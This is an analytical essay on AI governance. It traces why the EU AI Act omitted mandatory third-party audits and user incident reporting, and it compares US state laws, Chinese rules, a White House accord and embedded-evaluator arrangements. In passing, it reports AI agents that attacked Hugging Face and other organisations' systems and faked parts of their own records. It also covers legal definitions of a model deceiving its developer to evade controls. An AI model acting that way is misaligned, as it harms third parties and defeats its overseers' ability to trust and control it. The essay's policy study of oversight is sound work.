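The November plan included independent auditors, but they would have worked for the regulator. Digital Watch's *EU Council’s Spanish presidency proposes governance framework for AI foundation models* reports that the Commission could audit a model itself or delegate the audit to independent auditors or vetted red-teamers. The auditing clause that Stanford CRFM based on Spain's position would instead have made the developer responsible for the audit.

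France, Germany and Italy had meanwhile turned against the Spanish approach, and Bareis (2023) dates the deadlock to a negotiating session on 10 November. Eight days later, the three governments circulated an informal position paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), which called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" and rejected a two-tier system for foundation models. Developers would have to produce a model card, a document describing their model's capabilities and limits. The card might mention red-teaming, but the paper proposed no role for outside auditors and would have imposed no penalties at first.

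The Commission answered the next day with a compromise that kept the tiers and introduced codes of practice for the most powerful models. Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* judged that the compromise weakened the regulation overall. Spain's secretary of state for AI, Carme Artigas, said negotiators should be open to changing the rules as long as they kept the transparency requirements, according to IAPP's *Countries offer conflicting resolutions on EU AI Act negotiations snag* (2023).

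The provisional agreement of 9 December 2023 included obligations for foundation models, as SwissCore's *Agreement reached on Artificial Intelligence Act* reports, so the three governments did not get the self-regulation they had asked for. But the finished Act gives auditors no right of access. The Decoder found the remaining mention of outside testers in Recital 114, part of the Act's preamble, which says developers should test their models "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". A recital helps courts and officials interpret a law but creates no duty of its own, and under this one a developer can choose internal testing.

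### Whether reporting by users was ever in a draft

No official draft seems to have included reporting by users, though an unpublished version might have. The closest provisions were rights to complain. Parliament's text let affected people complain to a supervisory authority. The Spanish plan let the Commission open an investigation in response to a complaint. France, Germany and Italy wanted companies to have "an easy way to report" a developer that broke the code of conduct. All of these, like most of the complaint routes in the final Act, were for reporting alleged rule-breaking.

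The Ada Lovelace Institute's *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023), a briefing from a research institute in London and Brussels, recommended that the AI Office document and publish serious incidents, including near misses, and that whistleblowers and affected people be able to report them. It also recommended that developers run a complaint system so that users could quickly report serious risks. Developers would fix the problems they could and report the rest to the authorities, sparing regulators some work. The institute proposed these measures to strengthen the draft, which suggests that Parliament's text did not contain them.

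Another piece of evidence is that Stanford CRFM named no EU text as the source of its clause on reporting by users. Its proposal also appeared only five days before the final round of talks was due to begin.

Even the developers' own duty to report incidents may have been a late addition. *A law for foundation models* recommended incident reporting for the most important models as an improvement on Article 28b, so the article probably didn't already require it. The finished Act is probably stronger on this point than Parliament's version.

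### Six explanations

The two omissions therefore need separate explanations. Official drafts included some outside testing, which negotiators weakened, but nobody in the negotiations seems to have proposed reporting by users. This table ranks six possible explanations for the missing auditing duty by the strength of the evidence for each.

| Explanation | Evidence on auditing access | Evidence on reporting by users |
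|---|---|---|
| Opposition from companies and governments | Strong | Weak |
| The AI Office's own power to evaluate models | Fairly strong | Weak |
| Detail left to the Code of Practice | Moderate | Weak |
| Too few auditors and no standards | Moderate | None |
| The Act's basis in product-safety law | Weak | Moderate |
| Haste at the end of the talks | Weak | Moderate |

### Lobbying and industrial policy

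Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, a lobbying paper from October 2023, called a general requirement for external red-teaming "disproportionate". Google said there were no settled standards for how much access testers should get or which weaknesses they should look for. It doubted that there were enough qualified testers, and worried that one tester might learn the secrets of several competing companies. It wanted access to its systems to remain "a measure of last resort".

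The Act's rule on access is fairly close to what Google wanted, because access depends on a request from the AI Office. But Google also opposed using computing power to decide which models faced stricter rules, and the Act does use it. The similarity on access therefore doesn't show that Google's paper was the cause.

The three governments were open about their industrial motive, writing in their paper that regulation should allow "European players" to emerge in the global race for AI. The Future of Life Institute concluded in *Protect the EU AI Act* (2023) that the governments were presumably protecting two developers, Mistral AI of France and Aleph Alpha of Germany. According to Stanford CRFM, Mistral had complained loudly about the burden of compliance. These complaints could plausibly have influenced the French government, but neither source documents this or reports that Mistral objected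 to outside auditors in particular.

European AI companies were not united against audits, however. Aleph Alpha co-signed the European AI Forum's statement, which criticised the Spanish plan as bureaucratic and unclear but accepted outside scrutiny of closed models. Under its proposal, testers vetted by the AI Office would regularly try to make these models misbehave before release, and independent auditors would check the developer's compliance with the rules afterwards. A developer that published its model and certain documents would have no further obligations. Some companies may therefore have liked audits best when they applied mainly to closed rivals.

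Smaller businesses had their own reasons to want rules for developers. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which the Future of Life Institute says spoke for 45,000 companies, argued that businesses building on a model should not carry a disproportionate share of the burden. The Mozilla Foundation's *The AI Act Foundation Models From Gridlock to Go Ahead* similarly noted that a start-up might be unable to fix a flaw built into someone else's model. Researchers, think tanks and campaign groups also backed the Spanish plan in a letter described by the Open Markets Institute's *Major researchers, think tanks, CSOs support Spanish foundation models risk management approach*.

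The timing fits the theory that opposition weakened the auditing provisions, but not perfectly. External testing had apparently become optional by 7 November, before the three governments published their paper. But they had already been objecting to the Spanish approach, and Google's paper dates from October. Most likely, opponents failed to stop binding rules but made the supporters of those rules settle for less. External testing was an obvious provision to give up because it was one of the more intrusive ones.

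This does little to explain why the Act left out reporting by users. The three governments' paper doesn't mention it, and there was no official proposal for anyone to lobby against.

### The AI Office and the Code as substitutes

Negotiators may have thought the Act already provided for outside experts through the AI Office, and the drafts give this some support. *EU's AI Governance Framework Takes Shape* describes the November plan, under which an auditor could request access to a model through a programming interface and a warning from a scientific panel could trigger an audit. The final Act includes a similar panel and lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model.

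The independent auditors in the Spanish plan thus survived in another form. But the plan included both adversarial testing and audits by the Commission, so its drafters evidently did not think one made the other unnecessary, which weakens this explanation. The available documents also do not show that anyone gave up a duty on developers in exchange for a power for the AI Office.

Negotiators may also have expected the Code of Practice to deal with outside evaluation. Google had proposed leaving the details of risk assessment to voluntary codes, and the three governments wanted codes to replace rules in the Act. The Commission's November compromise gave codes a place alongside binding rules. A few days earlier, Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, had considered leaving the subject to later measures. He told reporters that doing so might break the deadlock but that "delegating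 is not the desired scenario", according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*.

The 2025 Code calls on its signatories to use external evaluators, so in that respect leaving the matter for later worked. But its drafters made that choice well after the deal, so it can't show what the negotiators intended in December 2023. A law can also establish a duty and leave the details for later, as the Stanford clause on auditing did. The Code therefore better explains why the Act lacks detail than why it lacks a duty.

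### Missing auditors and standards

In 2023, people on different sides of the debate about regulation considered AI auditing immature. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, who wanted stronger rules, found persistent problems, including the lack of evaluation standards and of an auditing ecosystem. *A law for foundation models* suggested that developers first disclose more data, so that scientists and civil society could find some of the risks and the few qualified auditors would have less to do. The three governments objected to "un-tested norms" in general.

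Standards were not going to arrive quickly either. *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that the European standards bodies often take up to three years to produce a standard, and can take longer on technical subjects. When the guide was written, the Commission had not even drafted a request for standards on general-purpose models.

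These difficulties were real, but lawmakers still required developers to evaluate their models by state-of-the-art methods, which also lacked a standard. The Act also lets the Commission appoint experts, who will have to come from the same small pool as other auditors. Because the Act's strictest rules covered so few models, compulsory audits would not have needed many auditors. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggested that regulators bring in independent experts until they had enough expertise of their own. The shortage was therefore a better reason to phase audits in than to leave them out.

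It was no reason to reject reports from users, who need no qualification to describe what a chatbot told them. *A law for foundation models* described incident reporting as "far easier" to require than outside audits.

### Product-safety law and the rush to finish

The AI Act follows the pattern of EU product-safety law, which makes the manufacturer responsible for showing that a product meets the rules. Google used this to argue against outside testing. It said product-safety law relies on companies to assess themselves and on regulators to check the results, and that foundation models should be treated the same way unless there was a concrete risk.

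But product-safety law did not force negotiators to leave out outside assessment. It often requires an outside assessor for riskier products, and the Act itself requires one for some biometric systems. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed that notified bodies also assess foundation models before release. The product-safety framework was also a poor fit for foundation models. *A law for foundation models* points out that it works well for products with a narrow purpose, such as toasters and toys, while a foundation model has countless possible uses.

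Product-safety law better explains who files incident reports. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, and a drafter who needed a rule for powerful models could easily have followed the same pattern. That would put the duty on developers alone, without anyone having decided to exclude users. This is a guess about drafting habits, but it fits the lack of any recorded argument over user reports.

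Haste may also explain why nobody added them. *A law for foundation models* describes Article 28b as the product of a "first brainstorming" at the end of Parliament's negotiations. Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reports that Parliament and the Council ended another meeting on 27 November without progress on foundation models. The final round was nine days away, Belgium was about to take over the Council presidency from Spain, and the 2024 European elections were approaching. According to a news report reposted by AIPressRoom, negotiators had a preliminary deal on advanced models but were still arguing over police use of biometric surveillance.

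Genna (2024) recalls in *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* that uncertainty persisted after the provisional agreement, until the member states' ambassadors approved the text on 2 February 2024. An idea without the support of a government or institution had little chance in those conditions. But the Ada Lovelace Institute had been asking for user reports since September, so time pressure can't be the whole explanation.

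Haste is a much weaker explanation for leaving out third-party auditing, because outside testing had been under discussion for two months, with detailed arguments on both sides. The phrase "internal or independent external testing" also looks like a deliberate compromise.

### Was it a mistake?

There is a good case that lawmakers were right not to require audits in 2023. Without standards or enough qualified auditors, compulsory audits could have become a formality, as they largely did for hiring software in New York. An expert appointed by the Commission is also likely to be more independent than one hired by the developer, and a code is easier to revise than an EU law. Three of the EU's largest countries also opposed any binding rules for foundation models, so Parliament might have lost the rest of the chapter if it had insisted on audits.

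Critics can reply that the Commission may never use an optional power. A duty with a starting date would have given auditors a reason to train and set up firms. The Ada Lovelace Institute cited research from other industries in which audits by accredited third parties were better than self-assessments or audits by paid contractors. It wanted developers to prove to an outside assessor that a model was safe before releasing it widely. The Future of Life Institute warned that companies can ignore or abandon a voluntary code, as X, formerly Twitter, did when it left the EU's code on disinformation. Meta's refusal to sign the AI code supports part of that warning.

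Lawmakers could have met both concerns by setting a date or a condition for introducing audits. The three governments had similarly suggested a period of observation before penalties, followed by sanctions if developers repeatedly broke the code and did not correct the problem. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted the AI Office to be able to impose further obligations on exceptionally capable models. With either mechanism, the Act could have started without compulsory audits and added them once there were enough auditors.

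Leaving out user reports is harder to defend. The main argument for doing so is that the AI Office did not yet exist and would have had few staff to read them. That could justify starting with a simple form for serious cases, or with the Ada Lovelace Institute's plan to send complaints to the developer first. The institute also cited a survey of 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society in which 96 per cent supported a group of measures that included recording AI incidents. Lawmakers may have had good reasons to leave user reports for later, but there is no sign that they ever discussed such reports.

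## Which other laws and agreements have adopted these safeguards?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law regulating frontier model developers. All three laws require developers to report the most serious incidents to the state. Only Illinois also requires them to hire an independent auditor, and that requirement does not begin until 2028. For now, the outsiders with the deepest access have it because of promises Anthropic and OpenAI made in September 2026, after both companies' models had broken into other organisations' systems.

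The table compares the state laws with China's rules and with a voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House.

| Regime | Who must admit auditors | Auditors' access | Who may report | To whom | By when | Maximum penalty | From |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Nobody | None | Developers and the public | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat (developers only) | $1 million a violation, for large developers | January 2026 |
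| New York RAISE Act | Nobody | None | Developers, perhaps the public | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | All necessary materials | Developers; employees through a hotline | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours, or 24 hours for an imminent threat | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027; audits from January 2028 |
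| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody (voluntary) | By agreement | Not covered | – | – | None for staying out | January 2027 (SB 813) |
| China | Nobody, but officials may inspect | – | AI providers, network operators and users | Regulators | Promptly for illegal content; 1 to 4 hours for serious cyber incidents | Set by other laws | August 2023; November 2025 |
| White House accord | Six signatories (voluntary) | By agreement | Not covered | – | – | None | September 2026 |

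### California's form for the public

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. According to the California Governor's Office (2025) and the California Legislature's summary of the Act, both companies and the public would be able to report potential critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters. On paper, California has the reporting channel for outsiders that the Stanford group found missing from the EU's Act.

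Under California's AI safety law, developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*. Members of the public can also report incidents and have no deadline. According to the code section, reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, a report includes the date, a plain description, whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model, and the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident. An outsider will rarely know whether internal use was involved, and would have to make a legal argument to explain why the incident qualifies.

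That argument would usually be hard to make. The Act's definition covers four kinds of event. Two of them, stealing or tampering with a model's weights and losing control of a model, count only if they cause death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the Act sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

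The nurse who hears about children with paracetamol poisoning could fill in the form, but nothing in her account would qualify. The attack on Hugging Face comes closer, but it injured nobody, so only the fourth kind could apply. Some of the agents had faked parts of their own records, which looks like deception, but OpenAI could answer that the fakes were small tests and don't show a higher risk of catastrophe.

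On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over that attack. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he alleges a public nuisance and a breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. A claim under the Unfair Competition Law can be based on violations of other statutes, so SB 53 may still become part of the case, but neither reported claim depends on it.

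SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests. It also requires large developers to send the Office confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, information no outsider could supply. Employees who suffer retaliation for reporting dangers can sue. The law firm Wilson Sonsini contrasts this right with the bar on private suits in New York and Illinois.

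### Audits dropped along the way

California had first tried to require audits through SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that the bill selected models by their cost and size, which could give the public false confidence while smaller, specialised models went unregulated. He also objected that it did not account for whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. His veto message did not single out the audits.

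A summer 2025 draft of SB 53 still required annual audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed them before the final vote. After the last amendments, the California Legislature (2025) summarised the developers' duties as publishing safety frameworks and transparency reports and reporting critical incidents. Legislators had also extended the deadline for reporting incidents from 72 hours to 15 days. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* calls SB 53 a strategic shift after critics accused SB 1047 of imposing heavy-handed mandates. That is a law firm's interpretation, though it fits the order of events. The only remaining provision on outside assessment requires large developers to describe their approach to using third parties, but doesn't require them to use any.

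New York's bill shrank in a similar way. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* lists four things the original bill would have required developers to do: have a safety plan, have a third party review it, refrain from firing employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. The final law has no audit requirement or whistleblower protection, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

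The third-party review was probably dropped before Governor Kathy Hochul made her changes to the bill. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* describes the version before those changes as requiring annual safety reviews, but doesn't mention an outside reviewer. That version also set maximum fines of $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, both of which the final law cuts by 90%. According to eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*, Hochul presented the law as building on California's to create a "unified benchmark". This explains the convergence in general but includes no specific objection to audits.

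New York kept its 72-hour deadline. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Hochul signed the final text on 27 March 2026 and that a new office in the state's financial regulator will write detailed rules. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026) mentions two reporting channels for critical safety incidents. One may be open to the public, since the amendments closely follow California's law, but a wiki's summary is weak evidence for that.

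### Illinois and the first audit duty

Illinois followed the same template but added the audit duty that the other two had dropped. Its SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, passed the legislature in May 2026 with support from both parties, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) dates the audit duty from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

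According to DLA Piper's (2026) summary, the auditor must be independent and experienced, follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules, and receive access to "all necessary materials". These could include much more than the public interface. Nobody has yet tested whether "necessary" covers a model's weights or its developer's internal messages, and the developer and auditor may well disagree.

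Carahsoft, a technology reseller, adds that the auditor can have no financial interest in the developer. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send both to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. This disclosure rule addresses one of New York City's problems with hiring software, where employers could quietly withhold a bad audit. However, the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, the same arrangement that produced false pollution readings in Gujarat.

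The standard the audit applies may be a bigger weakness. The audit checks whether a developer complies with the Act's rules on its frontier AI framework, the document that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The Act lists the subjects the framework must cover, such as cybersecurity and internal use of models, but the developer writes the commitments on each one. A developer that promised to test whether its models could help with biological weapons, but set no score at which it would delay release, could pass just by running the tests.

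Illinois requires incident reports within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel for staff, give employees who report monthly updates, and summarise the disclosures for directors every quarter. Covered employees can also use the attorney general's workplace hotline. These provisions help people who see failures from inside the company, but they do little for outsiders such as customers or hospitals.

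### Accrediting auditors before anyone must hire them

California took up auditing again in 2026, with two laws that govern auditors. According to CIO Dive, Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which sets out how third-party organisations can assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, describes its framework as voluntary, so developers can decline to use the "independent verification organizations" that the state's Government Operations Agency will oversee.

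An earlier version would have created a commission to write minimum and advanced standards for audits and to decide when auditors should lose their registration, according to the California Assembly's analysis. An early draft of AB 1405 addressed developers' worries about leaks by listing when an auditor could disclose a client's information. The exceptions included answering a regulator's official inquiry and submitting to a quality review by other professionals, according to the California Legislature's analysis of that draft. Without such exceptions, a confidentiality rule could stop anyone from checking the auditor's work.

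A registry could relieve the shortage of recognised auditors that opponents of compulsory audits point to. But California does not require anyone to hire its auditors, so they will depend on demand from other places, such as Illinois in 2028. Virginia's SB 384 is even more cautious, requiring officials to study whether a system of verification organisations would be feasible.

At federal level, DLA Piper describes a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, from one legislator of each party. The federal government would license and oversee verification organisations, and large frontier developers would have to hire them for audits. This is close to the overseen private auditing that Guha and colleagues recommended. The draft has no legal force, since discussion drafts are circulated for comment before a bill is formally introduced. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal had proposed a different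 approach in September 2025, in a bill that would require developers to submit advanced models to a Department of Energy evaluation programme.

Federal action could also weaken the states' laws. IAPP reports that the White House has ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and has threatened states' broadband funding. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, however, describes a clause that lets Illinois designate federal rules on incidents or audits that are at least as strict as its own. A developer that complies with the designated rules would then satisfy Illinois's rules too.

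### China's older duties

China has no law like SB 53, but other rules there cover some of the same events. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Users can complain to regulators about a service that breaks the rules. Officials may inspect a provider, which must explain its training data and how its algorithms work on request. The inspectors work for the state, and "illegal content" includes political speech, so these powers serve censorship as well as safety.

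The other set of rules covers cybersecurity incidents in general. Since November 2025, the operator of an affected network has had at most four hours to report a relatively serious incident, or one hour if it runs critical infrastructure. If an attack like the one on Hugging Face happened in China, the victim would have to report it within hours, whether or not it knew that an AI agent was responsible. The rules would not cover bad medical advice from a chatbot.

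### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control: technical safeguards, an internal team that checks them, an outside assessor, and an independent board committee that receives reports from both. The companies agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to determine whether their controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.

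The word "evaluator" allows the companies to use something less rigorous than an audit. The accord names no common auditor or testing method, and the signatories will draw up standards among themselves. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, reasonably asked who audits the AI auditors, though her firm sells the accredited assurance she was writing about.

The White House's four-point AI accord does not set up a channel for reports from users or victims. It acknowledges that turning its steps into law may make sense as the technology develops, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

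### Two versions of an embedded evaluator

Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised more than this. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", but on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information.

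Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was Faculty, which belongs to the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer they assess, a condition Accenture would not meet.

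The arrangement with METR is much stronger. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had moved into its offices. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that they have company equipment and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk evaluators. They generally can't see customer data, lawyers' privileged messages or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR may say publicly that a redaction was excessive.

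OpenAI took longer. In October it dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them believed that the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations:

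- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. It sets its own priorities within that run.
- **Apollo Research** will have six people at OpenAI for four months, to judge whether models could secretly work against their developer and whether anyone would notice.
- **Transluce** will spend six weeks reviewing the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
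- **Goodfire**, which studies models' internal computations, will help monitor and debug training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the terms fall well short of Altman's pledge. The assessors can't read the company's internal chat system, and none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can often approve the individual assessors and choose which staff they speak to. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the assessors' own announcements support much of the criticism.

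Apollo's agreement shows how such terms work. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from the logs. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings, so readers would learn that information was missing but might not learn what it was.

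*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September by the AI governance research institute GovAI, recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least once a quarter, and clear procedures for escalating a serious concern. Both companies can be compared against these recommendations. OpenAI's pilots with Apollo and Transluce are too short to count as continuous. If both began on the day of OpenAI's announcement, Transluce's six weeks would end in late December and Apollo's four months in mid-March 2027. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A longer second assessment may follow in early 2027.

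OpenAI says the pilots support its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is plausible because the accord sets no minimum for access or duration. The other four signatories' arrangements are less clear.

### Why reporting by developers spread first

Developer reporting is the most widely adopted of these safeguards. California, New York, Illinois and the EU require it, and China requires it for some events. Only Illinois requires frontier developers to give auditors access. California clearly invites reports from the public, but its definition of a reportable event excludes almost everything the public is likely to see.

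One reason is that a state can require reports before it has any qualified auditors, and a narrow law avoids the sorting and follow-up that reports from the public would need.

Much of the rest comes from states copying one another. Once California had a law its governor would sign, New York rewrote its own to match, and Skadden finds that Illinois generally follows both. Companies benefit from similar rules, and legislators can point to a precedent. But states that copy the duty to report incidents also copy the narrow definition of an incident.

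Illinois legislators passed their audit duty in May 2026, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, so that incident can't have been their reason. The voluntary commitments came after the attack, when OpenAI and Anthropic had to persuade the public that they could control their models. An outside assessor can help a company do that, while a public complaints form mostly gives it more problems to account for. This may be why the accord provides for assessors but not for reports from outsiders.

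### Results so far

By December 2026, SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force, and no auditor had yet begun work required by Illinois law. The number of laws therefore shows what legislators were willing to pass, but is very little evidence of whether the safeguards reduce harm. The states also copied from one another, so the three laws are not independent judgements that the approach is sound.

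Developers have long argued that giving auditors deep access would put their secrets at risk. Anthropic has now given METR such access inside the company, while withholding a short list of things, including the architecture. If this continues without a leak, other developers will find blanket refusals harder to defend. The limits of current testing science may still keep METR's presence from making Claude safer. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that test results often reveal little outside the specific settings of the test.

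The first official figures on incident reports should come from California, whose Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly anonymised summaries from January 2027. In his lawsuit, Bonta counts the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 known incidents. If the summary contains only two or three reports from the whole industry, a narrow definition of a reportable incident will be a likelier explanation than a year with few incidents.
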